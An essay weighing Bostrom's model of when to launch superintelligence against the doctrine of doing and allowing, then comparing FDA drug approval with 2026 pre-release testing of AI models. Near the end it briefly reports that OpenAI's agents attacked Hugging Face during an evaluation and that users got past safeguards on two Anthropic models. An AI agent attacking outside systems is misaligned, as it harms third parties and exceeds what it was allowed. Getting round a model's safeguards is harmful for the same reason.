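In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long it is worth waiting to build superintelligence. He thinks building it is more like having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal heart condition than playing Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might save most of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing, but it might also kill everyone.

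He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, their yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, they all die immediately.

If the only options are to launch now or never, and *x* is the chance of catastrophe, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

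Hardly anyone would launch at 97%. Bostrom doesn't suggest doing so, because this first model leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

### Eight months or eleven years

In his second model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other things. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best waiting time for many combinations, including these:

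| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Best wait if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if it falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 6.8 months |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The 8.1 months can be checked roughly by hand. If the risk starts at 20%, a year's wait reduces it to 18%, which saves two people in every hundred. But if people have 40 years left on average, one in 40 of them (2.5%) dies each year in the model. Four-fifths of those would have survived a launch, so the wait also loses two people in every hundred. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so only a short wait is worthwhile. More exactly, if the risk falls by 10% a year, launching becomes the better choice in the model once the chance that the system kills everybody has fallen to about 18.6%.

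However, people in the model die much too fast. If 2.5% of the world's population died each year, that would be more than 200 million people, but 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. The difference arises because Bostrom gives everyone the same risk of dying every year, whereas most real people have a low risk now and a high one when they are old. At the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, the same calculation gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. (It is closer to ten if we allow for today's population getting older.)

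Bostrom adds several refinements. If people care 3% less about each successive year, for example, the eight months become 2.6 years. He also expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it.

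Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. His reading fits some of Bostrom's results, but not the ones that recommend waiting a decade. In the public discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that even people who care only about the living want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, only as one part of a more plausible view.

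Another reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The best wait at 20% risk then rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about another thousand years.

### Costs and harms

Bostrom writes about the "continuing costs of mortality", but he doesn't say whether people who impose a delay do harm to those who die in the meantime or merely allow it. When he warns that a badly run pause "could do more harm than good", he is talking about results. His model gives a death from a failed launch the same weight as a death from old age.

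If a company launches a system that kills people, the company has done harm. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing should give less weight to the deaths from waiting than to the deaths the system causes, if waiting only allows those deaths to happen.

This adjustment is easy to add to Bostrom's model, though he doesn't make it himself. If a death from the launch counts *w* times as much as a death from waiting, the risk at which launching becomes best falls from 18.6% to 18.6% divided by *w*. When *w* is 2, the eight-month wait becomes a little over seven years. Each further doubling of *w* adds about six and a half years, the time the risk takes to halve.

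The doctrine is a claim about what can justify a harm, not really a multiplier, and nobody knows what number to use. But even a modest weight lengthens the wait from months to years. The adjustment also assumes that delay merely allows people to die. If delay does harm too, the deaths on both sides count equally and the wait is eight months again.

### The surgeon and the scientist

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, says that faster AI progress is justified largely by its benefits to the billions of people alive today, including faster medical advances. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, a supporter of acceleration with much the same view wrote that a pause would probably cause grave harm to billions of people. A critic objected to the word "harm", and the two debated the point.

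The supporter said that if he got cancer and somebody had stopped the cure from being developed in time, that person would have harmed him. Calling it a lost benefit wouldn't change the fact that he died. The critic answered that people sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, because the factory harmed them, but nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure, or an agency that turns down her grant application.

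The supporter then compared a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving your life. The gunman has surely harmed you, the supporter argued, while the scientist only declines to help. The critic agreed about the gunman but denied that force was what mattered. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone. And someone who forces a scientist to retire harms her, but not the people her discoveries might have helped.

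Lawsuits are a poor test of whether someone did harm or allowed it. The surgeon who walks out breaks a duty to his patient, so her family can sue him whether she bleeds to death from his incision or dies of her original disease because he didn't finish. He has done the harm in the first case, but Woollard would probably say that he allowed it in the second, since all he withdrew was his own work.

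The critic seems right about force, though. Suppose the gunman kidnaps a medical student who would have qualified in five years and saved somebody's life in ten. He has used as much force as he did on the surgeon, but it would be odd to say he harmed that future patient. The surgeon's patient already has an operation arranged, and the gunman takes it away from her. Her case resembles that of the policeman who stops a firefighter from bringing a net to a burning building.

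Now suppose he kidnaps every medical student in the country for two years. Hospitals run short of doctors and patients die. It no longer sounds odd to say that he harmed the patients, even though no patient had an arrangement with any particular student. Perhaps this is because everyone takes a steady supply of new doctors for granted. If so, the supporter's best hope is to show that AI progress is like that supply.

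Towards the end of the exchange, the critic conceded that anyone who dies early suffers a harm. He objected that "a pause would cause grave harm" also implies that the people behind the pause are responsible for it, and a policy that harms people needs a better defence than one that fails to help them. He suggested saying instead that a pause has a cost in human lives, and noted that Bostrom is careful to talk about costs. But he thought even that wording treats fast progress as the default for measuring losses.

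He is right that people can skip a step in the argument when they use the word "harm". Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that slowing other people's work can feel as though it has a higher burden of proof than getting on with your own. That feeling is partly right, because a ban interferes with the developers, and the government owes them a justification for their lost business and freedom. With his gunman example, the supporter demands a much weightier justification, the kind a killer would owe his victim. To support that demand, he needs to show that the patient has lost something that was hers.

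### A claim on something nobody has invented

A treatment is a barrier in Woollard's sense, since it stops a disease from killing the patient. A treatment that doesn't exist yet is at most a potential barrier, but Woollard treats preventing a barrier from forming the same way as removing one. For either to count as doing harm, she requires the victim to have a claim to the barrier that doesn't rest on need, or the owner's permission to use it.

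If a thief steals medicine that a patient, Nora, has bought or that a charity has put aside for her, he does harm to her, as Bob does when he takes Victor's car. If the thief takes it from a warehouse before anybody has ordered it, Nora's only connection to it is that she needs it, so on Woollard's account he robs the company and allows Nora's death. That verdict is uncomfortable, but Woollard says the same about a stranger's car that happened to be parked in the right place.

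An undiscovered cure is further out of Nora's reach than the medicine in the warehouse, because nobody can have sold it to her or set it aside for her. A company may intend to sell whatever it finds to anyone who can pay, but that doesn't yet give Nora permission to use anything. Even the villagers in Impoverished Village were closer to receiving help than she is, because an accountant was about to send them aid.

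Patients might have a stronger claim in a few cases. The critic in the discussion made an exception for scientific work that the public has already paid for. That seems right, and a government that withheld the results might be taking something from its taxpayers. But a pause in training new models wouldn't withhold existing results, and paying for past research doesn't give taxpayers ownership of research that somebody might do next year.

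Patients also give tissue samples and medical records to research projects. Suppose a project promised Nora early access to any treatment it found in return for her samples and records. She would then have a contractual claim, and if a new law shut the project down, she could say with some justification that the government had taken her protection away. But the project would have promised her only a share of whatever it found, without guaranteeing that it would find anything.

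Even a good claim to treatment has limits. If Nora's surgeon plans to give her a kidney from an unwilling donor, the police may stop him, and they don't do harm to Nora by doing so, because her contract never entitled her to somebody else's kidney. Her claim to the help of an AI system that would find her cure is doubtful for the same reason if the system also has a substantial chance of killing other people. The supporter of acceleration admitted that his case depended largely on the risk being low.

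Bostrom's comparison with surgery also fits badly here. A heart patient decides about her own operation and takes the risk herself. Launching superintelligence would be more like operating on everybody at once. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, since the old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. A healthy 20-year-old who died in a failed launch would lose decades of life to an operation she could safely have put off.

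So Woollard's rule about barriers implies that a pause would nearly always count as allowing the deaths of patients like Nora. Her other rule, about what people take for granted, might still lead to a different conclusion.

### One pause, several baselines

Suppose governments ban the training of more powerful models for two years but let people keep using existing ones. Nora has a disease that will kill her in three years unless it is cured. AI would have led to a cure in two and a half years, but the pause delays it to four and a half, so she dies. Whether the lack of a cure departs from the normal course of events depends on what we count as normal.

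One candidate is the recent trend of companies releasing more powerful models every few months. Two years without one would be a sharp break from that trend. If people take the trend for granted, the absence of new models could be part of what kills Nora, and the governments would have done harm.

But a trend depends on when we start measuring. Amodei thinks that AI began to advance much faster in the summer of 2026. If we project the slower pace from before that summer, Nora's cure might take four years even without a pause, and she would die before it arrived. Measured against that trend, the pause deprives her only of the benefit of the recent acceleration.

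Another possible baseline is the world as it is now. Nora has no cure today, and the pause leaves her without one. Her lack of a cure doesn't depart from this baseline, so the governments merely allow her death. A new and more dangerous model would depart from it.

Bostrom would object that we aren't choosing between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", because people die under either policy. That is true, but a course of events can be normal without being safe. This baseline's real weakness is that the present world includes research already under way. A photograph of a ball in mid-air shows it hanging there, but balls don't normally hang in the air. If we include the research and its direction, the baseline becomes the recent trend again.

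The remaining candidate is what people are entitled to expect. Nora is entitled to competent care with the treatments that exist. It is hard to see how she could be entitled to an invention by a particular date, so the pause seems merely to allow her death. Other people are entitled to expect nobody to expose them, without their agreement, to a serious risk of being killed, which counts against building a dangerous model.

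However, the reasons for the pause may matter. Suppose the governments don't believe AI is dangerous and impose the pause as a favour to a company that has fallen behind. Citizens are entitled to expect better, so it becomes more plausible that the governments have harmed Nora. But then we have to know whether a pause is justified before we can say whether it does harm, which is the usual problem with a normative baseline.

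| Baseline | Is Nora's missing cure a departure? | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|
| The trend since summer 2026 | Yes | Harm |
| The slower trend before it | No | Allow harm |
| The world as it now is | No | Allow harm |
| What people are entitled to expect, if the pause has good reasons | No | Allow harm |
| What people are entitled to expect, if it is a favour to a company | Perhaps | Perhaps harm |

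The pause and its effect on Nora are the same in every row. Opponents will naturally describe those two years as a delay, while supporters will describe them as leaving things alone. The experiments on wording suggest that such descriptions affect people's choices, so each side may find its own baseline obvious.

Woollard's rule helps narrow the choice because it applies only to departures from what people take for granted, not to every departure from a trend. Whether people take AI progress for granted is partly a factual question.

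### What do people take for granted about AI?

Past forecasts offer some evidence. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. They expected the best model to score about 13% by mid-2022, but it scored about 50%. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) have also underestimated AI progress.

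Even skilled forecasters failed to predict such a pace, so it is hard to argue that people took it for granted. If a pause had begun in mid-2022, AI's mathematical ability would have stopped far above the level the forecasters had expected for that date.

But forecasts are limited evidence of what people presuppose. People may have misjudged the speed of AI progress while still assuming that there would be some every year, and a complete halt would contradict that assumption. Their expectations may also have caught up with the actual pace since then. And forecasts of test scores are weak evidence of when anyone expected a cure for cancer.

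Several opinion polls have found that most Americans would like AI development to go more slowly. People who have an opinion about its speed are at least aware of it, which is some reason to doubt that it belongs to the unnoticed background. But they gave these opinions when a pollster asked, and most of us could also give an opinion about the oxygen in our bedrooms if asked.

The polls are better evidence of what people want than of what they expect. If "normal" means what people think ought to happen, most Americans don't seem to regard rapid progress as normal. But they may still expect it to continue, just as residents who complain about speeding on their street still expect cars to speed. The polls also don't show that people would support a pause that delayed a cure for someone they loved, and a majority's opinion doesn't settle what Nora is entitled to.

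Perhaps people take technological progress in general for granted. Some opponents of a pause argue that its supporters have the burden of proof because governments don't halt most new technologies. Grace replies that restraint is common. She thinks people have pursued human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power, among other technologies, much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. In the 1970s, researchers who were learning to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on their own work. Grace is guessing how fast each field could have moved, but the examples make it difficult to treat a slowdown as unheard of.

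Grace also points out that useful technologies can easily stall even when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Penicillin would have saved many of them, yet nobody says that the scientists of the 1930s killed them. A law against studying mould would have been much worse than neglect, but mainly because somebody would have chosen it. Patients had never heard of the drug, so its absence would have surprised them no more under such a law than it did under neglect.

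The coroner whom Foot used to explain sequences would probably treat Nora's death in the same way, naming the disease on her death certificate but not mentioning that nobody had invented a cure, just as the coroner wouldn't mention that Jones wasn't wearing a suit of reinforced steel when the tree fell on him. For now, most cures that AI might find are like the steel suit. People hope for them, and some predict them, but hardly anyone would find their absence puzzling.

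This could change for a particular treatment long before it changes for AI progress as a whole. Suppose a model has already designed Nora's drug, tests have gone well, and her doctor has told her she can start taking it in March. If she doesn't get it then, people who know her will ask why, and the reason can no longer be that nobody had invented it.

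## Drug approval and the testing of AI models before release

Even after a model has designed Nora's drug, an American company can't sell it to her until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that it is safe and effective. That usually takes years of trials, and people die while they wait. Yet hardly anyone regards the wait as an interruption. Drug approval is therefore a test case for whether a required wait can become the normal course of events, and whether deaths during it then need less justification.

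### How waiting became the rule

In 1937 a company could sell Americans a new medicine without testing it on anyone. That year a firm sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*, Congress required manufacturers to prove scientifically that a new drug was safe before selling it.

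The 1938 law still allowed sale by default. A company could sell its drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period, normally 60 days. By the FDA's count, companies had submitted 13,000 applications by 1962. One was for the sedative thalidomide, which FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey used the 1938 law to refuse. Outside the United States, women who had taken thalidomide gave birth to thousands of babies with severe deformities.

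This near miss helped push the Kefauver-Harris Amendments through Congress in 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell it just because the FDA had not objected. The response was slightly odd, since the old safety rule had kept thalidomide off the American market, at least when Kelsey applied it.

Before 1938 a company could assume that it was free to sell what it made, and for the next 24 years it could assume this after a short wait, unless somebody objected. Since 1962 it has had no right to assume that it will ever sell a new drug. Patients can assume that somebody has tested the pills in the pharmacy, though not that a promising drug will reach them soon. If an FDA reviewer approved a drug without opening the file and it killed someone, the missing review would contradict what everybody takes for granted. On Woollard's rule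 about presuppositions, the reviewer might have helped to do the harm, like the actor who stays at home. The rule would not have supported that conclusion in 1937 about an official who had never examined the sulfanilamide.

### Flanigan's case against approval

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan thinks the approval requirement wrongs patients. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, a review of her 2017 book of the same name, Anomaly says she argues that patients should have far more control over the risks they take with their health. She starts from informed consent. A doctor may not treat a competent adult who refuses, however unwise the refusal, because it is the patient's body. In Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), Flanigan argues that this right also applies outside the doctor's office, so patients may buy unapproved drugs as well as refuse approved ones. She would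 still have officials certify drugs and publish what they know about the risks, but officials could no longer forbid a sale.

Cato Unbound's *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (2017), a reply by a supporter, quotes her best point, that people can consent to take a dangerous drug but "cannot consent to policies that cause them to suffer or die" while they wait for one that might help. It adds that the process takes an average of 14 years and costs $1.4 billion per drug. Much of that goes to trials, though, many of which a careful company would want to run anyway.

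The people waiting for a drug to be approved can often be identified. Bess Stillman, a doctor, told New Hampshire legislators about her husband Jake, who died of tongue cancer before he could meet their daughter. A drug that might have kept him alive had not yet been approved. She wanted them to pass a bill giving patients access to drugs that have completed only the first phase of trials, which mainly checks safety and dose in a small number of people.

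Flanigan says in her book that regulators wrongfully kill patients by withholding experimental drugs. On Woollard's account of barriers, whether withholding a drug counts as killing depends on what the manufacturer has agreed to. Suppose a company has promised to send Nora its experimental drug, and an official stops the parcel. The official resembles the policeman who stops a firefighter from bringing a net, and if the drug would have worked, "kill" is close to accurate. But manufacturers often prefer to wait until their trials finish. American law already lets some dying patients take an experimental drug if the manufacturer agrees to supply it, but the manufacturer may refuse. If no company has offered Nora a drug, she has only a need for one, and the FDA merely allows her death. Flanigan's charge therefore fits only some of these deaths, although merely allowing a preventable death also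 requires a good reason.

The stranger had no right to shelter Victor with a lorry full of explosives, because it endangered children who hadn't agreed to the risk. The untested drug endangers Nora, who has agreed, so a defender of the FDA would have a weak case for saying that the company likewise had no right to offer it to her. Flanigan's argument is strong for medicines because the person who chooses the risk mostly bears it. It supports much less freedom to release AI models, since a model that willing customers buy can injure people who never used it.

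The best reply to Flanigan is that meaningful consent requires information, which approval rules help produce. The people who drank the sulfanilamide mixture didn't meaningfully consent to the solvent, because nobody had found out what it would do. A label can include only what somebody has learned, and companies learn most of that from trials they have to run before they can sell a drug. If Nora could buy the drug tomorrow, she would have less reason to join a trial in which she might get a placebo, and the company would have less reason to pay for a trial that might ruin its sales. Patients ten years from now would then have more freedom to choose their drugs but less information about them.

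Flanigan could answer that this makes dying people wait for the sake of strangers. That objection is serious on Woollard's terms, because the doctrine of doing and allowing protects people from being at the service of strangers. But the rule closes a market without obliging anyone to join a trial, and the two sides disagree about whether Nora is entitled to that market. A certificate that insurers and hospitals insisted on might also give companies enough reason to run trials. This seems to me the most promising version of Flanigan's proposal, though it would least protect desperate people who pay for their own treatment.

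### Counting the years of life

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated the benefits and harms of faster drug approval. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner. The economists estimated how much patients and companies gained from having drugs on sale earlier, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. For the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the faster system and later withdrew as unsafe. Even on extreme assumptions, patients lost about 56,000 years of life to these drugs, which is the most that slower review could have saved.

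In Bostrom's model, a believer in the doctrine could give extra weight to deaths from a launch, but a regulator has much less reason to do so. If the FDA approves a bad drug in good faith, the company that sells it does the harm and the FDA fails to prevent it. If the FDA is slow to approve a good drug, it usually allows the disease to kill. Both mistakes are mostly ways of allowing harm, so the FDA should give a year on either side about the same weight, and on these figures it was right to speed up.

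But the figures don't support abolishing approval. Companies had to run trials both before and after 1992, so the study only compares quicker reviewers with slower ones. Nobody can count the bad drugs that companies never submitted because they knew testing was required.

### Law or habit?

Where drugs need approval before sale, people don't presuppose that an unapproved drug will be available, and nobody is puzzled when a pharmacy doesn't stock one. Woollard's rule therefore gives no reason to count the drug's absence as part of what kills a patient. People may lack this presupposition because the law sets the baseline, or only because they have grown used to waiting.

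Using habit alone to set the baseline gives strange results. Suppose one patient died in 1963 because the new rule had delayed a drug they needed, and another dies today for the same reason. People in 1963 were still used to the old system, so by this standard the FDA may have harmed the first patient but merely allowed the second to die, even though it treated them identically.

If the law sets the baseline, the two patients' cases are alike, since the rule was in force both times. But then Congress could never do harm by banning anything, because every ban would make its own effects normal as soon as it passed. Suppose a government has forbidden pharmacies to sell insulin to a minority for 60 years, and the minority's doctors no longer mention insulin when they explain a death. The lack of insulin is now normal by both law and habit, but the government is still responsible for those deaths,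 and no choice of baseline should reduce that responsibility.

A settled rule seems to determine what people may expect of those who work under it, such as a reviewer or a company, but it can't justify the legislators' decision to pass it. That decision needs independent reasons, and the FDA's supporters have two good ones, the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters. Woollard takes a similar view of driverless cars, since she thinks some conventions would be bad however widely people accepted them.

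The law also works more simply, by changing what people are entitled to. A hospital that orders a new drug today does so on the understanding that the FDA may refuse to approve it. If the FDA refuses, the hospital loses nothing it was promised. Much of what looks like a shift in the normal course of events is a shift in entitlements, which Woollard's rule about barriers already covers.

### What AI developers must do before a release

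AI has no equivalent of the 1962 law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order to set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A classified test of hacking ability would determine which models it covered. Developers of those models may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the order authorises no compulsory licensing or pre-clearance.

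The Commerce Department still intervened that same month, ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users had got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as one of two cases of "improvised regulation" that summer. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

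In July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposed something closer to drug approval. He recommended a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Companies would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Axios reports that Amodei wants to go further, with a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

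In September, AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun working on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The plan then lost its federal overseer. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, so the companies plan to launch the body themselves by early 2027.

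The European Commission has stronger powers, but it mostly uses them after a model is on sale. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

| Arrangement | Review before release | Power to stop a release |
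|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 to 1962 | Compulsory | Yes, if the FDA objects in time |
| US drug law since 1962 | Compulsory | Yes, until the FDA approves |
| White House framework for AI | Voluntary, up to 30 days | None under the June order |
| Hassabis's proposal at first | Voluntary, up to 30 days | None |
| Hassabis's proposal later | Compulsory | Yes, in the American market |
| European Commission | No approval needed | Can restrict market access |

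### Is approval becoming normal for AI?

The heads of the three leading companies all want outsiders to test models before release. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, with Anthropic and OpenAI holding models back although no formal agreement required it. The White House accord of September left room for a law, suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

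In December the six companies that signed the accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, also states that it is not meant to make requirements compulsory.

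Secrecy is another obstacle, because people can hardly take a rule for granted if they aren't allowed to read it. The White House finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

Outside testing of new AI models is becoming normal, but developers generally don't need permission to release them. AI regulation hasn't yet reached the point that drug regulation reached in 1938, when companies had to apply and wait before selling a new drug. A single disaster could change that quickly, as the sulfanilamide poisonings did for medicines.

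### Restraint before and after the rule

The Commerce Department's order in June is an example of restraint imposed before anyone had settled a rule. Suppose a hospital abroad was paying for Mythos 5 to check its computers, and an attacker broke in during the weeks when the model was offline. The hospital had no reason to expect an interruption, so it could complain that the government had taken its protection away, as could the hospital that would lose its model under the Sanders-Casar ban. But the hospital abroad would have no such complaint if the faulty safeguards had made Mythos 5 so dangerous that nobody was entitled to it.

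Suppose Hassabis's compulsory test had already existed and Mythos 5 had failed it. The hospital would never have had the model, and any contract for it would have depended on the result. An attacker might still break in, but the government would only have allowed the break-in. The same applies to a slowdown that the standards body ordered under powers everybody knew about. It would resemble the FDA halting a trial, while the same slowdown today would surprise many customers.

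This is a good reason to settle the rules before people depend on the models. It also tempts governments to keep useful models out, because people don't complain about losing what they never had. A test that did so for no good reason would be hard to defend even if it only allowed harm, and its victims would be harder to identify than Bess Stillman's husband.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

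A drug trial has a defined disease, a defined outcome and often a group of patients who don't get the drug. The company then sells the same molecule it tested. Hassabis expects to revise his tests about every three months because models outgrow them, and he wants secret tests so that companies can't train for them. Users may still find a way round the safeguards after a model has passed. A 30-day review can't give nearly as much assurance as a drug trial that lasts for years.

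Testing before release may also come too late. An experimental drug endangers almost nobody outside its trial, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The AI Security Institute warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A rule that governs only releases would not address those risks, so an equivalent of drug approval would have to cover what companies do with models internally.

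The biggest difference is that going without a capable AI model may make a hospital easier to attack with a rival's model, whereas going without a drug doesn't make a patient easier for someone else to poison. When the FDA withholds a drug, patients usually fall back on older treatments, though some turn to worse ones. From the 1940s to the 1960s, illegal sales of amphetamines and barbiturates gave the FDA more trouble than all its other drug problems combined.

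The choice of which models to test therefore matters more for AI than for medicine. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its vetting, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Hassabis would test any sufficiently capable model, wherever it comes from and whether or not people can download it. His version is better, but it controls only what companies may deploy in the American market, and an attacker abroad who has downloaded a model doesn't need access to that market.
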